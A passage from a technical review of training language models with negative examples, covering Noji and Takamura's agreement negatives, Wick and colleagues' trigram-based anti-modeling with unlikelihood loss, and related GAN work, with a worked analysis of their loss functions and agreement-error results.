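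With δ set to 10, the loss is zero only when the right word is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one.

They tested the models on Marvin and Linzen's sentence pairs. Some of the hardest agreement cases had an object relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The author that the guards like laughs", where "guards" is an attractor. In a subject relative clause, as in "The authors that like the chef laugh", the subject of the main verb is also the subject of the clause. The table gives average accuracy in percent and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

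| Added loss | Across a prepositional phrase | Across a subject relative clause | Across an object relative clause | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 91.5 | 84.5 | 49.5 |
| Binary classification | 92.7 | 91.9 | 86.3 | 49.6 |
| Unlikelihood | 95.2 | 97.1 | 88.7 | 50.3 |
| Sentence-level margin | 98.8 | 99.6 | 93.5 | 56.4 |
| Token-level margin | 98.6 | 99.8 | 93.7 | 50.4 |

The LSTM in the first row, trained without negatives, scored 92.6% across a prepositional phrase, while Marvin and Linzen's LSTM had scored 57% with about the same number of parameters. Much of the earlier model's apparent failure to learn agreement came from how it was built and trained, and any gain from negatives depends on how good the baseline is.

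Both the unlikelihood loss and the token-level margin loss raised perplexity by less than one point, but the margin loss improved accuracy more. Across an object relative clause, the unlikelihood loss improved accuracy by 4.2 points, about as much as accuracy varied between runs (standard deviations of 3.1 and 4.1). The margin loss improved it by 9.2 points and varied less. The sentence-level margin loss gave nearly as high accuracy but raised perplexity by 6.9 points, and Noji and Takamura did not establish why.

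Unlikelihood training did not help in every case either. Accuracy on agreement inside a clause that follows a verb such as "said" fell from 96.1% to 92.7%. Noji and Takamura gave the models no negatives for the pairs with "ever", and used those pairs to look for side effects. On the harder pairs, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 48.5% with the unlikelihood loss, but this drop may not be real because the baseline had a standard deviation of 15 points there. With the token-level margin, accuracy was 64.1%.

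### Why the weight had to be so large

Noji and Takamura tried negative weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and reported that the unlikelihood loss worked only with a weight of 1,000. They tried nothing higher, so the best weight may be above 1,000. They did not explain the result, but the gradient suggests a reason.

In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the wrong form of a verb is usually improbable even when the model has not learned agreement. Suppose "is" is correct and has a probability of 0.05, while "are" has 0.001. The ordinary loss pushes "is" up by 0.95 and pushes every other word down by its own probability, which is 0.001 for "are". The unlikelihood loss adds α times 0.001 to the push on "are". With a weight of 1, that push doubles but remains negligible. The weight has to be about 1,000 for the total push on "are" to reach about 1, similar to the push on "is".

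But a weight that suits a wrong word with a probability of 0.001 is far too large for one with a probability of 0.01. Tuan and Wang (2024) point out in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* that the ordinary loss pushes all the other words down while the unlikelihood loss pushes them up, and that the unlikelihood loss has the stronger effect once the wrong word's probability exceeds 1/(1+α). That threshold is 0.5 for a weight of 1 and about 0.001 for a weight of 1,000. With a weight of 1,000, if "are" has a probability of 0.01 and "is" 0.05, the two losses together push "is" up by 1.5. They push a comma with a probability of 0.2 up even more, by 1.8, although the real text has no comma there.

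The token-level margin loss avoids both problems. The two words share a softmax denominator, so the difference between their log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Until that difference reaches the margin, the loss pushes the right word's logit up and the wrong word's logit down with a gradient of size 1, however improbable the words are, and leaves the other logits alone. Once the difference reaches the margin, the gradient is zero. This is consistent with the result that the margin loss improved agreement more than the unlikelihood loss did, at almost the same perplexity. But the margin loss requires a right word to compare with the wrong one, and a sentence generated by a trigram model does not come with a corrected version.

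Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), by contrast, used a weight of only 0.0001 in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, where they applied the unlikelihood loss to wrong solutions to which the model assigned especially high probability. They argue that a larger weight would make training unstable, because the gradient contains the factor p/(1−p), where p is the penalised token's probability. This factor is 99 when p is 0.99 and has no upper limit. However, it is multiplied by p_j, the probability of another token, which cannot exceed 1−p, so the gradient on any single logit is never larger than p. A small weight still makes sense because, at a probability of 0.99, the unweighted gradient on a penalised token's logit is 0.99 in size, while the ordinary loss gives an equally probable real token a gradient of only 0.01.

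The two weights differ by a factor of ten million, so a value that works for one kind of negative is little help in choosing one for another. He and colleagues avoided searching for a weight by measuring the gradients of the two parts of their loss at the start of training and setting the weight to make those gradients equally large. Even then, the balance shifts as the penalised tokens become less probable.

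### What happens when some negatives are missing

Noji and Takamura's rules produced the same kinds of error as the test contained, so some improvement was to be expected. They acknowledged this, and removed some of the negatives to see whether the models had learned more than a list of wrong words. In one experiment, they left out the negatives for all 13 verbs in the test. In another, they left out the negatives for one construction at a time, such as agreement across a prepositional phrase, and tested the model on that construction.

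Accuracy mostly fell only slightly. The largest drop shared by both experiments was in sentences such as "The senators like to watch television shows and are twenty three years old", where accuracy fell from 99.0% to about 90%, compared with 82.2% for the baseline. Most of this drop came from the verb "like", which the corpus uses far more often as a preposition. Accuracy was still 98% or higher in sentences that didn't use "like" or "likes" as a verb. The models had therefore generalized to other verbs and constructions. The exception was object relative clauses, where removing the construction's own negatives lowered accuracy more than removing the test verbs.

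Noji and Takamura conclude that negatives can be incomplete and noisy. Their experiments support the claim about incompleteness better than the claim about noise, because they withheld correct negatives but did not add false ones (good words labelled as bad). Trigram samples contain many false ones, because most short stretches of a sampled sentence are ordinary English.

Negative examples also did not raise accuracy across object relative clauses to the level reached across subject relative clauses. Object relative clauses are rarer, so Noji and Takamura added up to 680,000 sentences that contained one, increasing their number about eightfold. With these sentences and the token-level margin loss, accuracy reached at most 97.1%, on a subset of sentences with the same vocabulary as the subject relative clauses. Accuracy across subject relative clauses was 99.8%. They suspected that the LSTM's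 limited memory caused the difference.

They stressed that the method is limited because someone has to decide in advance which mistakes to penalise. Their program could switch verbs between singular and plural because they already knew that agreement was a weak point and had a tagger to find the verbs. They hoped later work would find a way to produce the negative examples during training, perhaps from other linguistic cues or outside knowledge.

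## October 2020: A negative distribution learned from the corpus itself

Wick and colleagues wanted negative data for natural language without writing grammar rules by hand, so they replaced rules like those of Noji and Takamura with a model fitted to the corpus. The researcher only has to choose what kind of model to fit. That choice determines which regularities the negative data share with real text, and so which ones the main model should rely on less.

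### The training procedure

Wick and colleagues call the method anti-modeling. It works as follows:

1. Choose a family of models with a known flaw. For n-gram models the flaw is the short window.
2. Fit a model of that family to the positive data. They used word trigrams and plain counts, without smoothing.
3. Take a batch of real sentences. For each one, sample a negative sentence from the trigram model, with the preceding sentence as the starting context.
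4. Compute the ordinary loss on the real sentences and the unlikelihood loss on the negative ones. Multiply the second by the negative weight α and add the two.
5. Adjust the main model to lower this sum, and go back to step 3 with the next batch.

One sample from the trigram model begins "the organization 's desire for pork tends to lock in business long-term". The model's counts are unsmoothed, so every three-word sequence in its samples occurs somewhere in the corpus. With smoothing, some samples would contain word combinations that never occur in the corpus, and the main model could learn to detect these from just the two preceding words. The preceding sentence, which serves as the starting context, has a limited effect because the trigram model uses only its last two tokens.

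Negative sentences are sampled during training, so the main model keeps getting new ones and cannot make them improbable by memorising them. The real sentences are the same on every pass through the corpus. Wick and colleagues chose a trigram model because it was the largest n-gram model they expected not to overfit their corpora. An overfitted model would produce near-copies of real sentences.

The negative data add no information about English to what was already in the corpus, whereas Noji and Takamura's did, because their program applied a rule of grammar. Wick and colleagues mention E. Mark Gold's theorem that, under certain assumptions, nobody can learn a language from positive examples alone. Trigram samples do not overcome this limit, because anyone with the positive examples could have produced them. The researcher adds a judgement that a model limited to trigrams is wrong about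 language, and training turns this judgement into a preference for some models over others.

### Distillation, data augmentation and adversarial training

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers, and adds a small term for the correct answer because the student usually cannot match the teacher exactly. Wick and colleagues describe their method as anti-distillation, with the trigram model as a bad role model. Their teacher is the weaker of the two models, and the student learns only from the words the teacher sampled, without their probabilities. The goal is also less definite, because only one set of predictions matches a teacher perfectly, while there are countless ways to differ from a trigram model, most of them worse.

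This method adds examples for the model to unlearn. Data augmentation, by contrast, adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirrored photographs, and the model learns them as if they were real.

The method also resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces fakes, a discriminator learns to tell them from real data, and each improves in response to the other. Wick and colleagues use no discriminator and keep their generator fixed, which lets the researcher control what the main model unlearns. They argue that a discriminator's yes-or-no output carries little information, while each token of a negative sentence carries log V bits, where V is the size of the vocabulary. That is about 13 bits for their vocabularies of about 10,000 words. But this is the information needed to identify one word out of 10,000, which is a poor measure of how much the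 model learns from the word. If the word is already improbable, penalising it changes the model very little.

### From a product of probabilities to a loss per token

The likelihood of a data set is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to all its tokens. Write L(D) for the likelihood of the real data and L(D′) for that of the negative data. Wick and colleagues start from the aim of making the first large and the second small:

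$$\text{maximise}\quad L(D)\,\big(1-L(D')\big)^{\alpha}$$

Training needs a loss that is a sum over tokens, so that each small batch of text contributes part of it. Taking the logarithm turns L(D) into such a sum, but not the second factor, because log(1 − p₁p₂p₃…) does not separate into terms for p₁, p₂ and p₃. Maximising log L(D) − α log L(D′) instead would give a sum, but it would have no upper limit. Lowering a negative token's probability from 0.1 to 0.0001 would improve the objective by 6.9α, and lowering it again to 0.0000001 would add another 6.9α. The model could keep improving the objective this way without getting better at predicting the real text.

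They therefore moved the "one minus" inside the product, so that it applies to each token of the negative data:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \prod_{x\in D} p(x)\;\prod_{x'\in D'}\big(1-p(x')\big)^{\alpha}$$

Here p(x) is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. The negative logarithm is the loss used in step 4:

$$-\sum_{x\in D}\log p(x)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{x'\in D'}\log\big(1-p(x')\big)$$

The second sum is the unlikelihood loss. Its terms cannot fall below zero, so making an already improbable token less probable barely reduces the loss. Welleck and colleagues had applied this loss to repetitions in the main model's own output, but here it applies to every token of a trigram-generated sentence.

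### A loose bound

The new objective is a lower bound on the original one, so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum for the original. Wick and colleagues appeal to Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages, but a simpler argument is enough. Imagine one independent event for each token of the negative data, with the token's probability p. The chance that not all of the events happen is 1 − p₁p₂…pₙ, and the chance that none of them happens is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If none of the events happens, then certainly not all of them do, so the second chance cannot be larger than the first:

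$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\;\le\;1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

The two sides can differ greatly. For a negative text of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, the right side is 1 − 10⁻²⁰, almost exactly 1, and the left side is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Such a model has a loss of almost zero under the original objective, but a loss of 2.1α under the new one.

The method works only because of this looseness, since the original objective would hardly train the model. If the main model gives the five words of the trigram sample "he visits the same time" probabilities of 0.05, 0.01, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.02, the whole sentence has a probability of one in ten million. Even if this were the only negative sentence, the original objective with α = 1 would push down each word's logit with a strength of about 0.0000001.

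The per-token loss pushes down on each word with a strength equal to that word's probability. It pushes hardest on "the", at 0.2, although "he visits the" is a good start to a sentence. The push on "time", the word that spoils the sentence, is only a tenth as strong. Giving "time" a probability of zero and leaving the other four words alone would fully satisfy the original objective, but the new objective penalises all five. So although one objective bounds the other, what the model learns depends on which one it trains on.

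### What an unrestricted model would learn

Wick and colleagues recognised that the model might come to fit straightforward sentences poorly. They did not calculate the size of this effect, but it is easy to calculate for an idealised model that can store a separate set of probabilities for every context (everything that precedes a word in its sentence).

Without negative data, such a model would learn the true probabilities. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the standard reason. The expected cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, so it is lowest only when the two distributions are the same.

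Now add negative data, and suppose that only two words, A and B, can come next. In this context A has a probability of q in real text, r in the negative data, and p under the main model. Let w be the effective weight of the negative data here, which is α times the number of visits that negative data make to this context for each visit by real text. The expected loss per real visit is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)\;-\;w\,\big[\,r\log(1-p)+(1-r)\log p\,\big]$$

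The first term in the bracket is for the negative sentences that continue with A, and the second for those that continue with B. Penalising B, whose probability is 1−p, has the same effect as rewarding A. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

$$p^{*}=\frac{q+w(1-r)}{1+w}$$

This is a weighted average of q, the true probability, and 1−r, the trigram model's probability for the other word. Suppose A is the next word in 10% of real cases but the trigram model uses it in 70%. At w = 1 the optimum is 0.20, double A's true probability, even though the negative data contain far too much of A. This happens because the other 30% of the negative data penalise B, and all the probability that B loses has to go to A.

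If the trigram model is exactly right, with q = r = 0.9, the optimum at w = 1 is 0.50. The optimum is also 0.50 for any other value that q and r share, so the model loses all information about which word is more likely. With a larger w, it gives the rarer word the higher probability.

Real vocabularies are large, and lost probability can go to thousands of other words. For word i, with real probability qᵢ above zero and negative probability rᵢ, the optimum satisfies

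$$p_i=\frac{q_i}{m+\dfrac{w\,r_i}{1-p_i}}$$

where m is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A word loses most if the trigram model often produces it. If wrᵢ is much smaller than m, the word's probability is simply qᵢ/m, so all such words keep their proportions to one another.

When one word is common and many rare words share the rest of the probability, the formula for the common word reduces to p = q/(1+wr). The table compares this case with the two-word case.

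| Real probability q | Negative probability r | Two words, w=1 | Two words, w=8 | Many rare alternatives, w=1 | Many rare alternatives, w=8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

When many words could come next, the word that the trigram model overuses loses probability, as intended. A word with a probability of 0.1 in both kinds of text loses less. The damage is greatest for words that are nearly certain in both. If such a word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.47, perplexity on real text at that position rises by half, even though the trigram model's prediction there was correct.

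Noise-contrastive estimation avoids this distortion because it includes the noise model's probabilities, which the unlikelihood loss omits. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang et al., 2024) similarly criticizes existing losses for negative examples because they lower the examples' probability without controlling the resulting distribution.

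More text would not remove the distortion. Wick and colleagues compare their negative data to a regulariser, an extra term that discourages overfitting. An ordinary regulariser, such as a fixed penalty on large weights, has less influence as the amount of data grows. Here each real sentence comes with a negative one, so the negative data has the same relative influence at any corpus size.

### Contexts that real text also reaches

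The amount of distortion depends on how often negative sentences pass through the same contexts as real ones, which they always do at the beginning of a sentence. If both models treat each sentence separately, the trigram model conditions on all the preceding words when it generates the first and second words. It therefore reproduces the real frequencies, which makes r equal to q and w equal to α. For example, if every sentence in the corpus that starts with "Hong" continues with "Kong", the optimal probability of "Kong" after that opening is one half for α = 1 and one ninth for α = 8.

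Later in a sentence, the trigram model can no longer use the opening words, and its errors make the penalty more useful. In an earlier example, the true probabilities after "the keys to the cabinet" were 0.1 for "are" and 0.001 for "is", while the trigram model gave them 0.003 and 0.06. With an effective weight of 8, and if all other possible words are rare, "are" is about 144 times as likely as "is" at the optimum, instead of 100 times. This change is in the right direction, but it is unnecessary for a model that already has the true probabilities.

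After a few more words, most negative sentences reach contexts that never occur in real text, such as "he visits the same". In these contexts, only the penalty affects the idealised model's predictions. The model can avoid the penalty completely by giving all its probability to words that never follow "the same" in the corpus, without changing its predictions in any context that occurs in real text. Its perplexity on negative data (negative perplexity) would become enormous, though it would have learned nothing about agreement or anything else. High negative perplexity is therefore not enough to show that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

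At the opposite extreme, if the main model were itself a trigram model, training on negatives would only flatten its predictions and raise its perplexity on real text. A trigram model uses only the previous two words, so every context it can distinguish also occurs in real text, with the same next-word frequencies as in the negative data. After "the cabinet" it would still prefer "is", by about fourteen to one instead of twenty to one at α = 8, if the other words are rare. It could never learn to prefer "are" after "the keys to the cabinet".

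So the method doesn't help a main model as limited as the negative model, and it does little for a model without limits. Any substantial benefit must come from a network between these extremes, which can use long contexts but cannot treat each one separately. Such a network uses the same parameters for "the same" in a real sentence and in a negative one, so one loss raises the probability of "time" after "the same" while the other lowers it. One way to satisfy both is to let the prediction depend on the earlier words. If the network learns that what someone visits is usually a place or a person, it can lower the probability of "time" in the negative sentence and keep it in the real one. Learning to find the subject of a verb would help in the same way with "the cabinet is".

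The network could also find an easier solution. It might learn to detect when a text has stopped making sense and from then on spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words, each word of a negative sentence would have a probability of 0.0001, and the unlikelihood loss for 20 words would total only 0.002. This solution requires some sensitivity to long-range coherence, but it need not change which verb the model rates as more probable after "the keys to the cabinet". It could still affect the agreement test of Wick and colleagues, which compares the probabilities of complete sentences, because a network that detects the wrong verb might give lower probabilities to the words after it. A large network trained on a small corpus could instead memorise the real sentences and treat everything else as negative. The objective does not favour the useful solution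 over either of these.

### When the negatives lie outside the data

Image researchers developed a similar idea at about the same time. In *Negative Data Augmentation*, Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021) trained GANs whose discriminator had to tell real images from a mixture of the generator's images and deliberately damaged ones (the negatives). They proved that, with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks, the generator still learns the true distribution if the negatives have disjoint support, meaning that no negative could be a real image.

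If the negatives lie only where real images never occur, the generator still does best by matching the distribution of real images, because its own images are the only fakes among the real ones. The negatives then don't change the ideal solution, and help only because training sets are finite. In one experiment, a GAN trained on pictures with exactly six dots produced pictures with two to eight. When Sinha and colleagues added pictures with four, five and seven dots as negatives, it produced pictures with six.

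They also tested negatives that were too close to real images or too far from them. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The scores are Fréchet inception distances, which measure how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). Without altered images, the score was 18.64.

| Altered images | Added as real examples | Added as negatives |
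|---|---|---|
| Quarters of the image shuffled | 98.09 | 12.61 |
| Image mirrored | 16.65 | 124.32 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.41 | 18.72 |

Shuffled images were the best negatives. Sinha and colleagues explain that shuffling preserves local detail but destroys the overall arrangement, which forces the discriminator to use the whole image. Trigram samples similarly preserve short runs of words but lose the overall structure of a sentence. Noise made almost no difference, presumably because no trained generator produces anything like it. Mirrored photographs badly hurt results because they still look like plausible photographs, so the generator had to avoid images it was also supposed to produce.

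Asokan and Seelamantula (2020), in *Teaching a GAN What Not to Learn*, calculated what a similar GAN learns when the two kinds of data overlap. If a is the weight on the negatives, p_d the real distribution and p_n the negative one, the ideal generator has the distribution

$$(1+a)\,p_d-a\,p_n$$

as long as this is nowhere negative. Where the two distributions agree, the formula returns p_d. With a = 1 and q = r = 0.9 in the two-word example, the word keeps its probability of 0.9, while the unlikelihood loss reduces it to 0.5. A GAN of this kind exaggerates the differences between real and negative data, but the unlikelihood loss also penalises what they have in common. The exaggeration can be severe too. For q = 0.1 and r = 0.7 the formula gives −0.5, and the best permitted value is zero, so the generator would never produce a word that occurs in a tenth of real cases.

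Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, also assume little overlap, in their case between valid and invalid designs. This is reasonable for ship hulls or bicycle frames, where a program can often check whether a design breaks a rule. Even so, they found that models trained with negatives tend to produce a few safe designs and avoid those near the boundary of what is allowed. They attribute this partly to discriminators like that of Sinha and colleagues, which put negatives and the generator's own output into a single class. Their own discriminator puts the two in separate classes, and they added a loss term that rewards variety.

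Sinha and colleagues left language for future work. Trigram samples fail their condition that the negative and real data have disjoint supports, since some of the samples are good sentences. Removing those would not be enough, because the unlikelihood loss applies to each word given the words before it. For example, "he visits the same time" is a bad sentence, but it shares its first three words with "he visits the museum", which is a good one. The unlikelihood loss penalises those words in the negative sentence, while the ordinary loss rewards them in the real one. For the unlikelihood loss, the supports would have to be disjoint at every word, which is impossible if sentences in both sets can begin with the same word.

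## October 2020: What unlearning trigram samples did to recurrent networks

In theory, unlearning trigram samples does not help a trigram model and does little for a model without limits. Wick and colleagues tested whether it helps real networks, mostly using LSTMs, a type of recurrent (word-by-word) network. They measured how well these networks predicted real and trigram-generated newspaper text, and then how often the networks made subject-verb agreement errors.

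### Better models also predict trigram text better

Before unlearning anything, Wick and colleagues tested how well ordinary language models predict trigram text. They copied three LSTM designs from 2014, with 200, 650 and 1500 hidden units (the numbers that make up the network's memory), and trained them on the Penn Treebank. *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), a list of published results, gives perplexities of 86.2 for the original 650-unit network and 82.2 for the original 1500-unit network on the development data (real text kept out of training). They also tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1,558 million parameters.

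The negative data in this test were samples from a separate trigram model fitted to the development data. The samples therefore consisted of three-word sequences from text the LSTMs had not trained on.

More passes through the corpus, more hidden units and more training text all lowered the LSTMs' perplexity on the real development data and their negative perplexity. Larger versions of GPT-2 also did better on both measures than smaller ones. The one exception was that negative perplexity gradually rose again late in training, after about 15 passes for the largest LSTM.

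GPT-2 had slightly higher negative perplexity than the LSTMs. Wick and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a known tendency of LSTMs to favour recent words. The training data could also explain it, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages, while this version of the treebank replaces every rare word with a placeholder and every number with the letter N.

Wick and colleagues took these results as a sign that standard training generalises too far and that bigger models trained for longer rely more on n-grams. That conclusion depends on what negative perplexity measures.

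### What negative perplexity measures

Write p_n for the trigram model and p_m for the main model. The main model's expected loss on trigram samples splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_n}\big[\log p_m(x)\big] \;=\; H(p_n) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_n \,\|\, p_m)$$

H is the entropy of the trigram model, which is its loss on its own samples. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the main model from the trigram model, which is zero only if the two give identical probabilities. Negative perplexity is the exponential of this loss per token. Since the entropy is the same for every main model tested on the same samples, a lower negative perplexity means that a model's predictions are closer to the trigram model's.

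Any model that learns English moves closer to the trigram model at first, because most short sequences in the trigram samples are ordinary English. An untrained network that gives each of 10,000 words the same probability has a negative perplexity of 10,000, so by this measure it looks free of n-grams, but only because it has learned nothing. Suppose a second network has learned which words usually follow which, and has an average loss of 4.5 on trigram samples, for a perplexity of 90. A third network also keeps track of the whole sentence. Its loss is 7.0 at the one position in five where a sample stops making sense, and 4.3 elsewhere, slightly better than the second network's. Its average loss is therefore 4.84, for a perplexity of 126. With these invented figures, negative perplexity falls from 10,000 to 90 and then rises to 126 as a network learns English.

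The late rise in the experiment is consistent with this explanation. Overfitting would also make a network worse at predicting trigram samples, but it would hurt predictions of unseen real text too. Wick and colleagues report that perplexity on the real development data improved over training.

The way the test samples were made increases their overlap with real English. They come from an unsmoothed trigram model of the development set, which is much smaller than the training set, so many of its word pairs occur only once. After such a pair, the model has only one possible next word, and it copies the real text until it reaches a pair with several continuations. One of the published samples contains "to use their clout to help insure the integrity of", to which a good language model should assign a fairly high probability.

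Wick and colleagues suggested summarizing the test by the gap between positive and negative perplexity. The ratio is safer than the difference. If positive perplexity falls from 120 to 80 and negative perplexity from 300 to 200, the difference shrinks from 180 to 120, but the network still tells the two kinds of text apart as well as before. Both losses have fallen by 0.41 nats per token, and the ratio is still 2.5.

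The paper considers the objection that n-grams are simply part of English, and gives two replies. The first is that the samples look different enough from natural language to settle most of the concern. But a sample can be nonsense as a whole and still be ordinary English at most positions, and most of its loss comes from those positions. The second reply is that if n-grams and English were too closely tied, no network could unlearn the samples without also getting much worse at real text. In the experiments, networks did unlearn the samples without getting much worse at real text. This shows that a network can learn to tell trigram samples from real sentences, but not that the ordinary network's knowledge of n-grams was doing any harm.

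Agreement errors are a more direct sign of harm, and larger LSTMs made fewer of them. Wick and colleagues list results from earlier papers for LSTMs trained only on real text. The error rate on sentences with four attractors fell from 34.6% with 50 hidden units to 13.8% with 350. If these networks followed the same pattern as those trained on the treebank, the larger ones were also better at predicting trigram text, yet nearby nouns caused them fewer agreement errors. Negative perplexity is therefore useful for checking whether unlearning has had an effect, but a low value is weak evidence that a model needs unlearning.

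### Raising the negative weight

Wick and colleagues next trained each of the three LSTMs on the treebank with negative weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and compared the results with ordinary training (a weight of zero). Negative perplexity rose sharply as the weight increased, far above that of any GPT-2 model. Perplexity on real text rose much less, except in the 200-unit network at high weights.

The test samples came from a trigram model fitted to different text, so the networks had learned something about trigram-generated text in general, not just memorised particular bad phrases.

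It is harder to tell how much the networks had learned, because perplexity magnifies changes in small probabilities. Lowering a negative token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the unlikelihood loss by only 0.01, but it adds 4.6 to the token's ordinary loss. If a network did this to one token in four and left the others unchanged, its negative perplexity would more than triple. The easy solution of detecting broken text and then spreading probability evenly would also raise negative perplexity sharply.

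The small rise in perplexity on real text is more informative. If a network could not distinguish real contexts from negative ones, a weight of 8 would lower a word's probability from 90% in both to about 11%, which multiplies perplexity at that position by eight. The modest overall rise suggests that the two larger networks could usually distinguish them, so the penalty fell mainly on the negative sentences. The 200-unit network was presumably worse at this because it had less capacity to make a prediction depend on distant words, so the penalty lowered the same probabilities that training on real text raised.

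Wick and colleagues conclude that perplexity "was barely affected", which is fair for the larger networks but not for the small one at high weights.

### Agreement errors with and without negatives

For the agreement test, Wick and colleagues trained new networks on the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, with negative data from a trigram model of the same sentences. They replaced rare words with part-of-speech tags, such as NN for a singular noun and NNS for a plural one. These tags make the task somewhat easier than in ordinary text, with or without negatives, because they show whether a rare subject is singular or plural. The 1500-unit network made 20 passes through the training set.

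The error rates below are for the 1500-unit network with ordinary training (α=0) and with a negative weight of 8. Multiplying each rate by the number of test sentences gives the approximate number of errors.

| Attractors | Test sentences | Error rate, α=0 | Error rate, α=8 | Errors, α=0 | Errors, α=8 | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,146,256 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8,024 | 13,755 | +71% |
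| 1 | 51,714 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1,448 | 931 | −36% |
| 2 | 9,151 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 430 | 256 | −40% |
| 3 | 1,942 | 7.3% | 4.1% | 142 | 80 | −44% |
| 4 | 546 | 8.9% | 6.2% | 49 | 34 | −30% |
| 5 | 161 | 12.9% | 7.0% | 21 | 11 | −46% |

The main result in the paper's abstract is the 46% reduction in errors at five attractors, from about 21 to 11. If one treats the two sets of errors as independent, the difference of 5.9 percentage points has a standard error of 3.3, so chance could plausibly account for it. The evidence is much stronger at three attractors, where errors fell by 44%, a difference of 3.2 points with a standard error of 0.7. The reductions at one and two attractors are based on even more sentences.

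These standard errors account only for the choice of test sentences. Networks trained in the same way from different random starting points can also differ, and in Noji and Takamura's experiments they differed by several points on the hardest constructions. Wick and colleagues do not report this variation for these rates. Agreement between the rows of the table does not show how large it is, because every figure in a column comes from the same kind of network with the same training. The large LSTM's results are more reassuring, because its error fell as the negative weight rose and each weight required a separate training run.

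The baseline was already strong before unlearning. Wick and colleagues compare their networks with recurrent neural network grammars, which build a parse tree as they process a sentence. The best published error rates for these grammars were 5.4% with two attractors, 7.8% with three and 8.9% with four. The 1500-unit LSTM matched or beat them with ordinary training alone. Part of that lead may come from its size, as Wick and colleagues acknowledge, and part from scoring the whole sentence, since the earlier work scored only up to the verb.

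The 200-unit network trained with a weight of 8 got 11.7% of sentences with five attractors wrong, slightly fewer than the 1500-unit network with ordinary training. But it got 2.8% of sentences with no attractor wrong, compared with 0.7% for the larger network.

### The total number of errors

About 95% of the sentences in the table have no attractor, so the first row dominates the total:

$$\begin{aligned}
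\alpha=0:&\quad 8{,}024+1{,}448+430+142+49+21 \approx 10{,}110\\
\alpha=8:&\quad 13{,}755+931+256+80+34+11 \approx 15{,}070
\end{aligned}$$

With negative data, the network made about 780 fewer errors on sentences with attractors and about 5,700 more on sentences without them. Its overall error rate rose by about 49%, from 0.8% to 1.2%.

The published rates are rounded to one decimal place, which matters when they are this small. A rate of 0.7% could be anything from 0.65% to 0.75%, and 1.2% anything from 1.15% to 1.25%. Taking the extremes, the increase lies between 35% and 65%. The counts are also slightly uncertain, since they add up to 1,209,770 and the paper gives their total as 1,211,033, but a difference of 0.1% cannot change the result.

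The full test set has 1,419,491 sentences. Most of the others probably have a noun between the subject and verb that matches the subject in number, as in "the key to the cabinet is". Local word statistics favour the correct verb in those sentences, so the total over the full set may well show no improvement.

Negatives would reduce the total number of errors only if sentences with attractors were far more common. The average error rate fell by 1.2 points on those sentences, from 3.3% to 2.1%, and rose by 0.5 points on the others. The gains and losses would balance if about 29% of sentences had an attractor, but only 5% do in this test.

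Wick and colleagues note the harm on sentences without attractors, and explain that the subject and verb are close together in these sentences, so trigrams are a good substitute for syntax. An idealised model shows how the loss could cause this harm. Suppose that "the keys" appears equally often in real and negative text, and that in both it is followed by "are" 30% of the time and "is" 0.1% of the time, with all other words rare. With a negative weight of 8, the best probability for "are" falls to about 9%, while that for "is" rises slightly. The correct verb goes from being 300 times as probable as the wrong one to only 68 times. An ideal model would still choose correctly, but a real network's predictions are imprecise, and with a smaller difference between the two probabilities, that imprecision could more easily lead it to choose the wrong verb.

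Wick and colleagues used agreement to test whether weakening n-grams makes a network rely more on syntax, not to get the lowest error rate. The experiment's success therefore depends mainly on the sentences with attractors, where local statistics mislead. With ordinary training, the network erred 18 times as often with five attractors as with none. Training with negatives cut that ratio to about 6, so nearby nouns clearly had less influence on the network.

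But the error rate on the easiest sentences, where the agreement rule and the shortcut usually give the same answer, rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. A network that had replaced the shortcut with the rule would not have got worse on these sentences. The rise suggests that training weakened the local statistics by more than the network's use of the rule could make up for. Some of the gain on harder sentences may also come from the words after the verb, since the test compares whole sentences. Comparing only the two verb forms would show how much.

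## October 2020: When the method helped and when it hurt

The large gains on sentences with attractors came from combining trigram negatives with a big LSTM trained from scratch on a small corpus. In their appendices, Wick and colleagues varied the n-gram length, the negative weight, the test sentences and the main model. Most other combinations gave smaller gains, and some gave losses.

### Windows of two, three and four words

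Wick and colleagues repeated the agreement test with negatives from bigram and 4-gram models. With bigrams, the 1500-unit LSTM improved at every weight, but less than with trigrams, and the 200-unit LSTM improved only at low weights. With 4-grams, errors on sentences with one attractor were more frequent than with no negatives, and the larger network also got worse on some sentences with more attractors.

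Bigram samples are probably too easy to recognise. They tend to go wrong within three words, so the main model can reject them by learning which three-word sequences are normal, without identifying a verb's subject.

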